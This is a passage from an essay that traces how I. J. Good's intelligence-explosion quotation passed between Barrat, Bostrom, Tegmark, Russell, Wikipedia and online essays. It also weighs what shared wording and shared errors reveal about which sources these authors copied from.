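| Russell, 2019 | Wiener, 1960 | One shortened sentence | Yes, with slightly different words |
| Russell, 2019 | Wiener, 1964 | Two sentences, with one cut | No |

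### Barrat, Wikipedia and online essays

Barrat's *Our Final Invention* is the most likely alternative to Bostrom as a source for Good. It came out on 1 October 2013, nine months before *Superintelligence*, and has much more about Good's life and opinions. *Scientific American* ran a favourable review on its guest blog that month, and the psychologist Gary Marcus discussed the book on the *New Yorker*'s website. Both magazines had covered Barrat's book before they published Koch's review and Khatchadourian's profile.

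The clearest case of dependence on a secondary source is a minor one, a class page by students at Roanoke College. The students name Barrat's book as the source of each of their quotations from Good. In one, which isn't in Bostrom's chapter, Good remarks that the machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, and would need to do so to make up for the problems their own existence had caused.

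The Gizmodo extract may have spread a shorter version of Good's famous passage, because Barrat first prints it there without the condition about docility. The extract also has a hyphen in "Ultra-intelligent" in the title of Good's article, which could help to identify copies.

Tegmark and Russell both keep the condition, so neither relied on that shorter quotation. Russell remarks that people usually leave out the caveats at the end, and Barrat had made a similar complaint six years earlier. Russell could have got this from Barrat, but anyone who has seen the passage a few times would notice the same thing.

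Wikipedia's influence is harder to assess. Its article on the technological singularity includes Good's passage, which is easy to copy. The article also gives a reference to the original, and few authors would cite Wikipedia for a quotation when they could cite the original instead. Many could therefore have copied the passage from Wikipedia, and few endnotes would show it.

Authors sometimes acknowledge reading online essays. In an endnote on Good, Russell cites Muehlhauser's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, in which Muehlhauser says that Good's paragraph "ran over me like a train". Russell also discusses the Slate Star Codex post on researchers who take the risk seriously. Tegmark's first endnote cites a long essay about superintelligence on the website Wait But Why. These references show that both men were reading the kind of website where such quotations circulate, but they don't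 show where either man copied his quotations.

### Authors who read each other's drafts

Many of the people who wrote these books knew one another. The philosopher Toby Ord worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute. He commented on an early draft of Russell's book and on parts of Tegmark's, and in 2020 he published his own book on existential risk, *The Precipice*.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, also read parts of *Life 3.0* before it came out. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky almost certainly knew about Good before reading Bostrom's book, since he had written a technical report on the intelligence explosion in 2013, and Bostrom cites Yudkowsky's earlier work on self-improving AI beside Good's article.

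Authors like these could have come across the same sentences in a draft, in a conversation or on a mailing list years before they used them, so quoting Good exactly as Bostrom does is very weak evidence of copying from *Superintelligence*. Repeating a mistake, such as the extra "that" in Bostrom's quotation from the Dartmouth proposal, would be much stronger evidence.
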